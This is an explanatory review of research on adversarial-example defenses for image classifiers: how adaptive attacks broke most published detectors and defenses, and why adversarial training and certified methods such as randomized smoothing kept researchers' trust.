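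| Unusual weight on the minor principal components | Worked on MNIST; found no difference on CIFAR-10 | Evaded it by changing only the major components |
| A classifier that sees only the major principal components | Not tested | Needed smaller changes than against an ordinary convolutional network |
| Principal components of the inner layers | First stage caught 62% on MNIST with 37% false alarms, and 56% on CIFAR-10 with 40% | Not needed |
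| A statistical comparison of two whole sets of pictures | Found no difference, even with 10,000 CIFAR-10 pictures | Not needed |
| Closeness to training pictures in the last hidden layer | Worked on MNIST; failed on CIFAR-10 | Evaded it on MNIST, with changes 86% larger |
| Disagreement between runs with random parts switched off (dropout) | Caught 75% on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10 | 98% success, with changes 80% larger on MNIST and about five times larger on CIFAR-10 |
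| Blurring the picture | Undid 80% of low-confidence examples | Succeeded with no larger changes |

Carlini and Wagner judged six of the ten detectors much less effective than people had believed, even against an attacker who did not know about the detector. This attacker only used a stronger attack than the designers had. The detector on the inner layers, for instance, had caught 99% of examples from simple attacks.

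The detector based on minor principal components found a real difference between normal and adversarial images, but the difference came from how MNIST images are laid out. The digits are centred in a larger frame, so the border pixels are almost always exactly zero. The minor components consist mostly of these border pixels, and adversarial examples usually had slightly positive values there. The difference disappeared on CIFAR-10, which has no such border. An attacker on MNIST could evade the detector by leaving the minor components unchanged.

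Dropout was the only one of the ten defenses that Carlini and Wagner say they did not completely break. When they attacked it with their combined function G, the detector still caught 60% of examples. They then made several fixed copies of the network, each with different parts switched off, and searched for a picture that all of them would misclassify in the same way, because the detector works by measuring disagreement between copies. This attack succeeded 98% of the time, but it had to change the picture about as much as an attack by someone without access to the network. The altered CIFAR-10 pictures still looked normal to a person.

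Carlini and Wagner tested their own rebuilt versions of seven of the ten methods because the designers did not release their code, even when asked. A rebuilt defense can be weaker than the original, as the later erratum on stochastic activation pruning shows. But most of the failures here were too large for a small mistake in rebuilding to explain, and the same kind of attack worked on several different designs.

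### Thirteen defenses from leading conferences

The study of ICLR 2018 came next and at least partly broke seven of nine defenses. By 2020 most designers were testing their defenses with adaptive attacks, which are tailored to the defense being tested. To find out whether this had made the claims reliable, Tramèr and colleagues selected thirteen defenses from three leading machine-learning conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS) and got past all of them. Only three of the thirteen papers had no adaptive attack, according to *Are adversarial example defenses improving?*, a post about the project by Carlini (2020).

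Their attacks needed no new techniques. Six themes recur in them, most of which point to something the original tests lacked.

One defense appeared to work because its designers attacked only part of it. It used a Fourier transform to compress each picture before classifying it, but the designers made their adversarial examples without the compression. They reported over 75% accuracy on digits when an attacker could change 55 pixels, although changing 25 is enough to make people read a digit differently. An attack that included the compression needed to change a median of 14.8 pixels, about the same as for an undefended model.

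Another way to break a complicated defense is to find the part that most affects its output. One classifier combined three networks and a four-part score for each category. Three of the four parts hardly differed between categories, so Tramèr's team attacked the fourth and brought accuracy below 5%.

They also changed the attack's goal when the obvious one was hard to reach. Aiming for each wrong category in turn is often easier than aiming for any wrong answer. An attacker can also try to give a picture the same internal representation as an ordinary picture from another category, which tends to get the picture past a detector too.

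Raising the loss used in an attack should always bring the attacker closer to success. One defense used a separate detector for each category, and its designers tested it by maximizing the highest score among the wrong categories' detectors. But raising every detector's score equally would increase that loss without changing the answer. An attack with a better loss cut the defense's robust accuracy from 55% to 37%.

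An attack with a good loss function can still fail if its search is unsuitable or too short. For an ensemble of networks trained to differ from one another, the designers reported 48% accuracy after ten steps of PGD. Tripling the step size cut this to 26%, running 250 steps cut it to 10%, and restarting three times cut it to 7%. A different attack, which starts from a badly distorted picture and moves back toward the original, cut accuracy to 5%, and to 0% when repeated.

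Combining a defense with adversarial training can work worse than adversarial training alone if the training uses a weak attack. ME-Net, which deletes random pixels and reconstructs the picture, kept 32% accuracy under attack when it was adversarially trained. The same network with adversarial training alone kept more than 40%.

None of the themes covers more than seven of the thirteen defenses. Tramèr and his co-authors conclude that no one can automate an adaptive attack, and they warn readers against using theirs as templates. Earlier papers had usually printed only the attack that worked, so designers reused it without learning how to find a new one. For each defense, the team therefore recorded why they had picked it, what they suspected on first reading, which experiments failed and how they found the final attack. In one case they noticed logits as extreme as those of defensive distillation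 and tried dividing them by a constant, but accuracy fell only from 24% to 18%. They dropped the idea and aimed directly at the points that the defense used to represent the categories, and accuracy fell below 0.5%.

#### k-Winners-Take-All

k-Winners-Take-All masked its gradients on purpose, whereas most defenses with masked gradients had them by accident. In each layer, only the k largest values pass through, and the rest become zero. A tiny change to the picture can alter which values pass through, so the output jumps around and the gradient at one point gives no information about the next. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the designers reported 13.1% accuracy for an ordinary network with this layer and 50.0% for an adversarially trained one. They also tried attacks transferred from a separately trained copy, which they considered the strongest black-box test.

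Tramèr and colleagues first ran PGD for 400 steps instead of 40, but the loss jumped up and down, and the attack found adversarial examples only by luck. They then plotted the loss along a line leading away from an image. Within a change of 0.1% of the input range, the loss stayed flat, jumped to another level, and stayed flat again, so the gradient at any point applied only to the small plateau around it.

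An attacker needs the overall slope across many plateaus. At each step, the team averaged over 20,000 random changes to the picture, each about as large as the allowed bound, and moved in the average direction. After 100 steps, accuracy was 0% for the ordinary network and 0.16% for the adversarially trained one. Adversarial training alone would have protected roughly half of the pictures at this bound, so adding k-Winners-Take-All had destroyed a working protection. Transfer attacks had missed this weakness because a separately trained copy can differ greatly inside, even with the same architecture.

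#### A detector based on noise

*The Odds are Odd*, a detector from 2019, starts from the idea that random noise disturbs adversarial examples more than ordinary pictures. Let z(x) be the logits for picture x, y the category that the classifier chose, i any other category and δ random noise. The detector computes

$$\bar\Delta_{y,i}(x) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_\delta\big[z(x+\delta)_i - z(x+\delta)_y\big]}_{s_1} + \underbrace{z(x)_y - z(x)_i}_{s_2}$$

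and rejects the picture if the sum is above a threshold for any i. The term s₁ is large when noise often pushes the answer toward another category, and s₂ is large when the classifier is very sure of its answer. The designers reported a 71.4% detection rate on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

The defense could detect each existing attack because one of the terms was too large. PGD raises the loss as far as it can, which produces overconfident mistakes and a large s₂. Attacks that look for the smallest change that works stop just past the border between two categories, where noise easily changes the answer back, so s₁ is large. The designers had also tried PGD with averaging over the noise, which lowers s₁ but leaves s₂ too high.

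A successful example has to look ordinary in both respects, and ordinary pictures already do. So Tramèr's team chose an unaltered picture x_t from another category and searched, within the bound, for a change to x that gave it the same logits, by minimizing

$$\|z(x') - z(x_t)\|_2^2$$

This always fooled the classifier, and the detector caught only 17% of the results. A more elaborate version of the detector, with ten sources of noise, caught 10%. With more checks, more ordinary pictures fail at least one, so the designers had to loosen the thresholds to keep false alarms constant. When the team also averaged their new objective over the noise, detection fell to 0%, below the rate of false alarms on ordinary pictures. Another group independently published a very similar attack.

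#### How complete the breaks were

Tramèr's team offered their adversarial examples or code to the designers of all thirteen defenses. Designers of twelve of them replied and confirmed the results. Their confirmation makes errors like the one in the pruning study less likely.

Not all thirteen defenses fell to zero accuracy. Mixup inference, which blends each picture with random others before classifying it, fell to 43.9%, from about 57% under its designers' own adaptive attack. The underlying network scores 42.5% without blending, so almost all of the remaining robustness came from adversarial training rather than blending. ME-Net kept 13% to 15% without adversarial training. The team traced this to the base classifier, which had become slightly robust from training on damaged pictures, as ME-Net's designers had suspected. The team expressly leaves open the possibility that some of these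 techniques could help if someone tested them properly.

### Four versions of one defense

In 2024 the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a top computer-security conference, accepted Sabre, a defense that processes each picture before an adversarially trained network classifies it. Its designers reported that the best attacks on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 succeeded only 11% of the time, down from 29%. In *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, Carlini (2024) noticed that some of the results could not be right. Accuracy on one dataset was about 93% at a bound of 0.5, where an attacker can turn every picture grey and leave nothing to classify. On recordings of spoken commands, accuracy was higher with an attack (95.68%) than without one (83.57%). The language model GPT-4 pointed out both problems when he gave it a published checklist for robustness tests and a screenshot from the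 paper.

The designers' test used BPDA, the stand-in gradient, on a processing step whose real gradient was usable. Carlini removed the stand-in by changing one line of code, and accuracy dropped to 0%. The designers then added a rounding step that their paper had not described. They had written a smoothed form of rounding, but its slope pointed the wrong way almost everywhere. Carlini used BPDA on this step, where it was needed. The designers had not supplied a CIFAR-10 model, so he trained one himself, and the attack succeeded on every picture.

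A third version came with the designers' own model. It rounded its inputs without smoothing, so PGD got a gradient of zero and the model seemed to keep 90% robust accuracy. Carlini left out the rounding while he computed the attack, put it back for the test and again got 0%. The fourth version had no rounding, and the designers' PGD attack raised its accuracy to 100%. Carlini reversed the attack's direction by putting a minus sign in front of the step size, and accuracy fell to 4%. In a talk, *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, he demonstrated what appears to be the same break on a defense he didn't name. The model scored 92% on unaltered pictures, and a one-character change brought its accuracy under attack down to 5%.

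According to Carlini, the designers told him privately that they meant Sabre to resist only the attacks in their paper. If so, no new attack would count as breaking it. But their paper described Sabre as "virtually as robust against adaptive attacks as it is against weak attacks" and reported no adaptive attack. The account of the correspondence is Carlini's, but the code changes are printed in full, so anyone can check them.

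The "Ensemble everything everywhere" defense had a similar problem with misleading gradients, and an adaptive attack broke it in the same year. Both breaks used techniques at least four years old.

### What the counts can estimate

The breaks of distillation, Sabre and the 2024 ensemble are single cases, so they don't show how often defenses failed. A researcher who attacks a defense and fails has little to publish, so a list of single breaks would look much the same whether nine in ten defenses were unsound or only one in three. The three group studies each tested a set of defenses, and together they report at least partial breaks of 30 out of 32. That isn't a failure rate for published defenses in general, because the studies drew from different pools. The 2017 study examined the earliest detectors, and the 2018 study examined defenses from one year of one conference, leaving out those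 with proofs.

Tramèr's team chose the thirteen defenses to illustrate different ideas. When two rested on the same idea, or seemed likely to fail in the same way, the team took only one. Carlini describes the thirteen as defenses that "looked interesting". If attackers are drawn to defenses that look weak, such a sample exaggerates the failure rate. The team gave mixed reasons for its individual choices. They were suspicious of the Fourier defense from the start, but they picked the method with a detector for each category because its designers "seemed to have done everything right", and they expected it to survive.

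They also state that they report every defense they initially selected, whatever the result. This rules out the most damaging kind of selection, in which a team attacks thirty defenses and reports only the thirteen it breaks.

Even if the thirteen defenses had been a random sample, thirteen failures would be compatible, at the usual 95% level, with one published defense in five being sound. If a share p of all such defenses were sound, the chance of finding no sound ones among thirteen would be (1 − p)¹³, which is 5% when p is about 0.21. Because the thirteen were picked by hand, even that limit doesn't strictly hold.

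Conference review may make the failure rate among published defenses higher or lower than the rate among all defenses. Carlini estimated that each of the three conferences was receiving between fifty and a hundred defense papers at a time. If reviewers reject the worst, the accepted ones should be better than average. But he complained that reviewers tended to accept only defenses with very high accuracy and claims that covered every threat model, and to reject modest papers with narrower claims. A defense with a faulty test is more likely to show very high accuracy than one with a sound test, so this kind of review would fill conferences with false claims even if most people working on defenses were careful. The failure rate among accepted papers would then be weak evidence about the careful, unpublished work.

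Carlini co-authored all three group studies and wrote or co-wrote the breaks of distillation, Sabre and the 2024 ensemble, so the record depends heavily on a small circle of skilled attackers. This is less of a problem than it sounds for claims of white-box robustness, because they cover anyone who respects the threat model, including the best attackers. But the counts don't show how often an average attacker would have succeeded.

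Some people accuse Carlini of picking easy targets, so in his talk he looks at the best models. Their accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 rose steadily until 2020 and then levelled off. That is evidence of slow progress, but it doesn't measure how often published defenses fail, since the claims made for the best models may be accurate even if most published claims are false.

The failure rate also depends on which methods a study includes. Across all the group studies, the only two defenses that kept the robustness their designers had claimed were forms of adversarial training from ICLR 2018. If Tramèr's team had added ten plain adversarially trained models to their thirteen defenses, the failure rate would have dropped sharply, even though the original thirteen would have been no safer.

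## Did researchers stop trusting single defenses, whole methods or a way of testing?

Researchers lost trust in all three, but to different degrees. Those who broke defenses came to reject one way of testing with almost no reservations. They judged whole methods less often and more cautiously.

### What the attackers rejected

Athalye and colleagues' example of a testable claim is 90% accuracy against an attacker with full white-box access who may change each value in a picture by up to 0.031. Breaking a defense shows that one such claim is false, but the same defense may still work at a smaller bound, and so may another defense built on the same idea.

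After getting past ten detectors in 2017, Carlini and Wagner went further and drew conclusions about kinds of detector. The ones that used a second neural network had done worst, which made sense to them because an attacker who can fool one network can presumably fool two. They thought that detectors working directly on pixel values were too simple to succeed. They also doubted that statistical tests could find adversarial examples unless the tests changed substantially, since one of the most powerful tests available had found no difference. But they called randomization the most promising direction for future work, because dropout, though they had beaten it, had forced them to make much larger changes to CIFAR-10 pictures.

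By 2019 researchers mainly criticized static tests, which use attacks that aren't adapted to the defense. Carlini and colleagues wrote that a defense must withstand such attacks, but that an evaluation against them is "of very limited utility". They saw no reason to study an attacker who doesn't know about the defense. The 2017 study of detectors had included such an attacker only to show that some detectors failed even against it. Carlini and Wagner regretted not having made this purpose explicit and discouraged others from citing the study to support such tests.

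Tramèr and colleagues made the same distinction in 2020. They got past all thirteen defenses they examined, but they denied claiming that the techniques "hold no merit whatsoever", and thought some versions might well make models more robust. They objected that the designers had not tested the defenses well enough to know.

Trust returns differently for a single defense, a method and a test. Once an attack refutes the claim that a defense is robust, the claim stays refuted unless the attack was faulty. A method regains some credibility as soon as someone finds a version that works. A discredited test doesn't become more credible when more defenses pass it, because the complaint is that fragile defenses pass it too.

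A defense that nobody has attacked yet might deserve distrust because it shares a mechanism with defenses that were broken, because earlier defenses have a bad track record, or because its own test was weak.

### Shared mechanism

If several defenses stop PGD for the same reason, and that reason has nothing to do with robustness, they should all fail. Gradient masking is the clearest example. A defense that only masks gradients gives no robustness, and we can know that without attacking it.

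This argument led to a prediction that could have failed. Tramèr's team chose k-Winners-Take-All because its designers had masked the gradients on purpose. If the defense had withstood their attack, it would have contradicted the accepted view that masking is a fundamental flaw, but the attack reduced its accuracy to 0%.

It is hard to show that a defense only masks gradients. Athalye's team had good evidence of this for PixelDefend, which cleans pictures with a generative model, because adding it to an adversarially trained classifier gave no more robustness than adversarial training alone. ME-Net is a less clear case, because training on damaged pictures had made its underlying classifier slightly robust, and the masked gradients had made that effect look much larger.

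The usual names for methods don't sort defenses by mechanism either. "Input transformations" covers five techniques in one paper from ICLR 2018, and Athalye's team needed different attacks for them:

- For random cropping and rescaling, they averaged over the randomness with EOT.
- For JPEG compression and reduced colour depth, they used the stand-in gradient, BPDA.
- The other two techniques delete pixels and reconstruct them, or rebuild the picture from patches of clean ones. These needed both EOT and BPDA.

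All five masked gradients, but a sixth transformation might not.

A randomized defense can look robust only because the attacker followed a single noisy gradient, but noise can also give real protection. *On the robustness of randomized classifiers to adversarial examples* (2021) bounds how much accuracy a suitably randomized classifier can lose under attack, and shows that adding Gaussian noise gives principled robustness to ℓ2 attacks. Randomized smoothing, a related method, comes with proofs, and researchers continued to trust it. Rejecting every defense that makes gradients noisy would have meant rejecting these methods too.

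The argument against purification by a generative model concerns the principle behind the method. The attack that defeats an idealized Defense-GAN would also defeat any other defense that replaces a picture with the nearest "typical" one, if some typical pictures are adversarial. Athalye's team found such pictures for one generator of handwritten digits, but someone would have to check each new generator.

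Detectors can look effective without masking. Many of them assume that adversarial examples have some telltale property. Carlini and Wagner found that the supposed properties came from particular attacks or from quirks of the digit images, and concluded that no known property generally separates adversarial examples from ordinary images. This removes the main reason to expect a simple detector to work, but it doesn't show that no such property exists.

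### Track record

Someone who has seen ten detectors fail will expect the eleventh to fail, even without knowing how it works. In the group studies, attackers at least partly broke 30 of 32 defenses, which supports this pessimism about published defenses, though there are problems with how the attackers chose which ones to test.

The broken defenses are much weaker grounds for distrusting any one method. Tramèr's team avoided near-duplicates, so their thirteen include few defenses of any one kind. All thirteen, though, had been evaluated in ways that missed a successful attack.

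A method's bad record may therefore reflect bad testing. If every detector that failed had also been tested weakly, we can't tell from the failures whether detection or the testing was at fault. Separating the two would require a group of detectors that their designers had tested well and a group of other defenses that their designers had tested badly.

The two defenses that survived the 2018 study don't settle the question, because both were forms of adversarial training and their designers tested both with strong attacks. The designers of cascade adversarial training claimed only 16% accuracy at a bound of 0.015, where ordinary adversarial training keeps over 70%. Athalye's team could not refute this claim and attributed its modesty to the designers' proper use of a strong attack. Good testing may have helped both defenses survive by keeping their designers from overstating accuracy.

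Extrapolating from past results would also have misled researchers about randomization. In 2017 it was the best of the ten methods that Carlini and Wagner examined, which would have led readers to expect too much from the next randomized defense. A year later, Athalye's team broke every randomized defense in their sample, and readers of that study might have dismissed the versions that come with proofs.

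Carlini and colleagues recommend a more modest use of the record, advising designers to try attacks similar to those that defeated earlier defenses of the same kind. An attacker can use a method's history to choose what to try first, but whether the defense deserves trust depends on the result of the new attack.

### A test that fragile defenses also pass

The remaining argument doesn't depend on how a defense works. If fragile defenses pass a test almost as often as robust ones, a pass says little about any defense. Bayes' rule gives the size of the effect:

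$$P(\text{robust} \mid \text{pass}) = \frac{r\,p}{r\,p + (1-r)\,q}$$

Here r is the share of new defenses that are robust, p is the chance that a robust defense passes the test, and q is the chance that a fragile one passes.

The following numbers are invented for illustration. Suppose that 10% of new defenses are robust and that robust defenses pass 95% of the time. They might fail the other 5% because of an error in the test, such as an attack that exceeds the allowed bound. Fragile defenses pass a static test 90% of the time, but they pass an adaptive test run by independent attackers only 10% of the time. For 1,000 new defenses, the expected results are:

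| | Static test | Independent adaptive test |
|---|---|---|
| Robust defenses that pass | 95 | 95 |
| Fragile defenses that pass | 810 | 90 |
| Chance that a defense that passes is robust | 10.5% | 51% |
| Robust defenses that fail | 5 | 5 |
| Fragile defenses that fail | 90 | 810 |
| Chance that a defense that fails is robust | 5.3% | 0.6% |

Passing the static test raises the probability of robustness only from 10% to 10.5%. Passing the adaptive test raises it to 51%. The defense is still about as likely as not to be fragile, because there were nine fragile defenses for every robust one to begin with. For a pass to raise the probability to 90%, fragile defenses would have to pass no more than about 1.2% of the time.

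More static tests don't help much. If a defense passed ten of them with independent results, the probability would rise only to 16%, and real results aren't fully independent. Carlini and colleagues point out that PGD and an older attack, the Basic Iterative Method, are nearly identical except for PGD's random starting point, so running both adds little to running one.

The calculation also shows that discounting a static test is different from judging a method, because it leaves the reader's starting estimate, r, unchanged. Someone with good reason to think that half the defenses of a certain kind work would still think so after ignoring a static test, and a pass on the independent adaptive test would raise the estimate to about 90%. The arguments from mechanism and track record are about r itself.

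In practice, fragile defenses probably pass non-adaptive tests at a high rate. Tramèr's team propose an informal "no-free-lunch" principle: for any given attack, someone can build a defense that stops it without being robust. Even a small mistake can produce such a defense. In one of the thirteen defenses they examined, the designers had unintentionally passed the network's outputs through log(exp(y)), which returns y unchanged in exact arithmetic but made the gradients unstable on a computer. Removing it broke the defense. Tramèr's team therefore want designers to base their case solely on adaptive attacks and move other results to an appendix, where they can serve as a sanity check.

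Publication raises the rate further. Designers presumably seldom publish a defense that fails their own tests, and they can adjust it until it passes. So nearly all published defenses, robust or not, have passed their designers' tests. This is also why the word "independent" matters in the example.

Nobody knows the true values of p and q, but researchers can learn something about them by checking the test itself. Carlini and colleagues suggest building deliberately broken models and confirming that the attack succeeds on them. The 2024 evaluation of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" defense included a similar check, and the designers' attack failed it 40% of the time.

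Because q depends on both the test and the method, a test can be informative for one kind of defense and almost worthless for another. This is how Croce and colleagues justified the entry rules of RobustBench, which excluded three kinds of defense:

- models whose gradients are generally zero;
- models that behave randomly;
- models that run an optimization loop while classifying.

These rules shut out many input transformations, most randomized defenses, and purifiers such as Defense-GAN that search for a clean picture. (Detectors fell outside too, since tools like AutoAttack cannot run on them directly.)

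The rules partly reflect distrust of whole methods. Croce's team wrote that defenses of these three kinds, unless they come with proofs, often make gradient-based attacks harder without becoming much more robust. They also knew of no defense based solely on zero gradients with competitive robustness. But the rules reflect a problem with testing too, because no standard attack gave reliable results on such models. A randomized model may give different answers to the same picture, so "robust accuracy" needs a different definition for it. The team accepted that randomization can improve robustness, admitted that the rules might bias the leaderboard, and promised to lift them if a reliable standard test appeared.

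### A proof about detectors

There is also a theoretical reason to be suspicious of detectors. Tramèr (2021) proved in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that a robust detector can be turned into a classifier that is robust to perturbations half as large.

A detector here is a classifier that can also reject a picture. It is robust on a picture x at distance ε if it labels x correctly and, for every altered version within ε of x, either gives the right label or rejects it. Requiring the correct label on x rules out a detector that rejects everything.

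The new classifier works as follows on an input x̂ that an attacker may have altered by up to ε/2:

1. Run the detector on x̂. If it gives a label, return that label.
2. If it rejects x̂, search for any picture x′ within ε/2 of x̂ that it accepts, and return the label it gives to x′.
3. If there is no such picture, guess.

Suppose the detector is robust on x at distance ε. If it labels x̂, the label is right, because x̂ is within ε of x. If it rejects x̂, the search can't come up empty, because x itself is within ε/2 of x̂ and the detector accepts it. The search may find some other picture x′ first, but the triangle inequality limits how far away that picture can be:

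$$d(x, x') \le d(x, \hat{x}) + d(\hat{x}, x') \le \frac{\varepsilon}{2} + \frac{\varepsilon}{2} = \varepsilon$$

So x′ is also within the distance at which the detector never gives a wrong label, and the classifier's answer is right.

Suppose a single colour value is originally 100, ε is 8, and the attacker changes the value to 104. The detector rejects 104, so the classifier searches from 100 to 108. Every value in that range is within 8 of the original, so any label the detector gives there is correct, and the detector is certain to accept 100. Error-correcting codes work on the same principle, because a code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

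Tramèr also proved the converse. One can turn a classifier that is robust at ε/2 into a detector that is robust at ε by rejecting any input within ε/2 of a picture that the classifier labels differently. Detection and classification are therefore equally hard, apart from the factor of two in ε and the computation the searches need.

The proof lets researchers compare a detector with robust classifiers, which have been studied much more. If a detector's designers report 90% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, their result implies a classifier with 90% robust accuracy at 4/255. The best classifier trained without extra data reached about 79% at that bound. Without this comparison, the detector's result may sound plausible, because people generally thought detection was the easier task.

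Tramèr applied this check to 14 published detectors. Many of the papers gave only error rates, so he estimated robust accuracy by subtracting the rate of false alarms, the rate of missed attacks and the ordinary error rate from 100%. This may count some pictures twice, which makes the implied claims look weaker than they were. Four of the results for CIFAR-10 were:

| Reported for the detector | Implied for a classifier | Best classifier at that distance |
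|---|---|---|
| At least 75% at 2.9 (ℓ2) | 75% at 1.45 | 30% |
| At least 56% at 4.0 (ℓ2) | 56% at 2.0 | 10% |
| At least 80% at 26/255 (ℓ∞) | 80% at 13/255 | 44% |
| At least 66% at 8/255 (ℓ∞) | 66% at 4/255 | 79% |

The ℓ2 figures are straight-line distances between pictures. For 12 of the 14 detectors, the reported results implied a classifier better than any known one, but none of the papers mentioned such a breakthrough. For handwritten digits, one detector's designers used a bound larger than the average distance from a digit to the nearest picture of a different digit. An attacker could swap one digit for another, so the reported result could not be right.

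The proof does not rule out robust detectors, and most researchers assume that robust classifiers can exist, since human vision seems to be one. It also does not show that any of the 12 results is false. Either the designers had unknowingly made a great advance in classification, or their tests were too weak. Most had tested only against fixed attacks. Tramèr treated those results as claims about every attack, though some designers may not have meant them that way.

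The classifier in the proof is also impractical, because searching for an accepted picture around every rejected input is intractable with a neural network. The detector results could therefore be right if unlimited computing makes robust classification easier. Tramèr replies that nobody knows how to turn extra computing into robustness, and that the limit seems to be data. Adversarially trained networks already resist attacks on all of their CIFAR-10 training pictures but fail on new ones, and his classifier needs no more training data than the detector did. He considers this a reason to doubt the detector results, but leaves open whether unlimited computing would help.

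Certified defenses give the theory some support, because their robustness figures are proven, so a weak attack can't inflate them. The best certified classifier that Tramèr considered had 39% robust accuracy at 4/255, and a certified detector had 37% at 8/255. At twice those distances, the classifier had 33% and the detector 32%. These results are close to what the reduction implies, though Tramèr considers the reduction less meaningful here because unlimited computing would plausibly produce better certificates.

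The proof covers one method and one way of limiting the attacker. It requires a distance measure that obeys the triangle inequality, and the usual measure for adversarial patches (the number of neighbouring pixels changed) doesn't obey it. Tramèr suggests looking for a similar proof about randomness at test time, but he doesn't have one.

Passing the check is also weak evidence that a detector works. The last row of the table is *The Odds are Odd*, the detector based on random noise. It passed because its reported results implied nothing extraordinary, yet Tramèr's team had already cut its detection rate to 0% with an adaptive attack.

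## Which defenses kept their standing, and why?

Adversarial training and certified defenses kept researchers' trust while most other defenses lost it. Adversarial training trains a model on adversarial examples generated against that same model, and the robustness reported for it held up when outsiders attacked it. The robustness figures for certified defenses come from proofs, so they don't depend on how skilled the attackers are.

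### Training against the attack

Adversarial training chooses the model's weights θ to make the worst-case loss as small as possible:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta), y\big)\right]$$

Here δ is the attacker's change to picture x. Training alternates between the two halves of the formula. For each batch of pictures, the engineers run PGD against the current weights, then adjust the weights to lower the loss on the attacked pictures. They then compute new attacks on the next batch using the updated weights. For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used seven PGD steps of 2 intensity levels each, keeping the total change within the usual limit of 8.

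This might not work, because changing the weights also changes which attack is worst. Danskin's theorem shows that if the loss is smooth and the attack finds the true maximum, the gradient at the worst-case picture gives a correct direction for updating the weights. Real networks meet neither condition, so Mądry's team relied on experiments and found that the loss on attacked pictures fell steadily during training.

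The attack used in training has to be strong. A network trained with a one-step attack at a large bound learned to handle the narrow set of images that this attack produces, but had no robustness to PGD. The network also has to be large. Small networks trained against PGD sometimes gave the same answer for every image.

Madry and colleagues trained a wide network on CIFAR-10 that classified 87.3% of unaltered pictures correctly, compared with 95.2% after ordinary training. Its accuracy fell to 56.1% under a one-step attack, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty. Under attacks transferred from a separately trained copy, it was 64.2%. Working attacks should produce this pattern, in which more steps do more damage and an attacker with full access does better than one without it. Athalye and colleagues noted that the designers had run all the checks for masked gradients. Their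 own attacks in 2018 found adversarial examples for some pictures but could not disprove the claimed robustness, and they recorded 47% robust accuracy at a bound of 0.031.

Mądry's team also made a modest claim, calling the CIFAR-10 result "still far from satisfactory", and they released the code and invited others to attack the model. The claim was modest because they had tested with a strong attack; modesty alone would not be evidence that a defense works. The designers of thermometer encoding tested with a weaker attack and claimed 79% on the same data.

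Croce and Hein later measured the model's accuracy under attack at 44.04% with AutoAttack, down from the claimed 47.04%. The original figure was only three points too high, and several newer defenses that claimed to beat this model turned out to be weaker than it.

### The name was no protection

Some of those weaker defenses were also forms of adversarial training. The table gives the robust accuracy that Croce and Hein report on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The usual loss is the one engineers train classifiers with. The alternative loss doesn't change when the model's logits are scaled up, so larger logits can't weaken the attack.

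| Training method | Designers' figure | Attack with the usual loss | Attack with the alternative loss | All four attacks in AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry's PGD training | 47.04% | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.04% |
| Feature-scattering adversarial training | 60.6% | 64.42% | 37.29% | 36.64% |
| Adversarial interpolation training | 68.7% | 71.40% | 37.54% | 36.45% |
| Bilateral adversarial training | 58.6% | 59.09% | 33.61% | 29.35% |

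The two attacks agree to within half a point on Mądry's model but differ by 25 points or more on the other three, which means that much of those three models' apparent robustness was only resistance to one way of searching for adversarial examples. Someone who trusted anything called "adversarial training" would have picked bilateral adversarial training over Mądry's version, because its designers reported higher robustness and it was more accurate on unaltered pictures (92.8% against 87.1%).

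Adding a second defense to adversarial training could also make it weaker, as thermometer encoding and k-Winners-Take-All did. The formula suggests that if the added part masks gradients, the attack used in training also fails, and the network learns from weak adversarial examples, much as it does in one-step training. PixelDefend added no robustness to an adversarially trained classifier, but it doesn't interfere with training because it cleans images before they reach a finished classifier.

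Athalye and colleagues also noted that adversarial training was hard to carry out on ImageNet, and that training only against ℓ∞ attacks gave limited protection under other distance measures. The ImageNet problem has since eased. Bunzel lists 30 robust ImageNet models, which average 46.69% robust accuracy at a perturbation bound of 4/255, half the bound used for CIFAR-10.

### Randomized smoothing

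All these figures are upper bounds, while a certified defense gives a lower bound. The best-known certified defense for large images is randomized smoothing. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) proved the strongest possible guarantee for it.

Take any classifier f. The smoothed classifier g gives the answer that f gives most often when someone adds random Gaussian noise to the picture:

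$$g(x) = \arg\max_{c}\ \mathbb{P}\big(f(x+\eta) = c\big), \qquad \eta \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

The noise η changes every value in the picture independently, and σ sets its typical size. Suppose f gives the most common answer, A, with probability at least p_A, and gives any other answer with probability at most p_B. Then no attacker can change g's answer by moving the picture less than a distance R:

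$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big)$$

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, it gives 1.28 and −1.28, so R = 0.25 × 2.56 = 0.64. R is a straight-line (ℓ2) distance, with colour values running from 0 to 1. An attacker could reach that distance by changing one value by 163 levels out of 255, or a hundred values by 16 each.

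The proof works by finding the worst possible f. When an attacker shifts the picture by δ, the whole cloud of noisy copies shifts with it, and if δ is small compared with σ, the old and new clouds mostly overlap. All we know about f is that it answers A on 90% of the old cloud. The worst case is that the other 10% lies exactly where the shifted cloud gains the most, on the far side of a flat boundary at right angles to the shift. Even then, the probability of answer A is

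$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\right)$$

At a distance of 0.5, this is Φ(1.28 − 1), or 61%, so A still has a majority. At 0.64 it falls to 50%, and the guarantee ends. Cohen and his co-authors also proved that nobody can certify a larger radius from these probabilities alone, since some classifier with the same probabilities would fail just beyond 0.64.

The theorem assumes nothing about f, not even that it has useful gradients, so gradient masking can't inflate the result. Averaging over the randomness, which defeated the randomized defenses of 2018, doesn't help an attacker here, because the smoothed classifier's answer is already an average and the theorem limits how far any attacker can move it.

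### What the certificate leaves out

Certified robustness costs accuracy. More noise allows larger radii but makes the pictures harder to recognize. Cohen's team reported these results for ImageNet, choosing the best noise level for each radius:

| ℓ2 radius | Correct on unaltered pictures | Correct and certified at that radius | Noise σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67% | 49% | 0.25 |
| 1.0 | 57% | 37% | 0.50 |
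| 2.0 | 57% | 19% | 0.50 |
| 3.0 | 44% | 12% | 1.00 |

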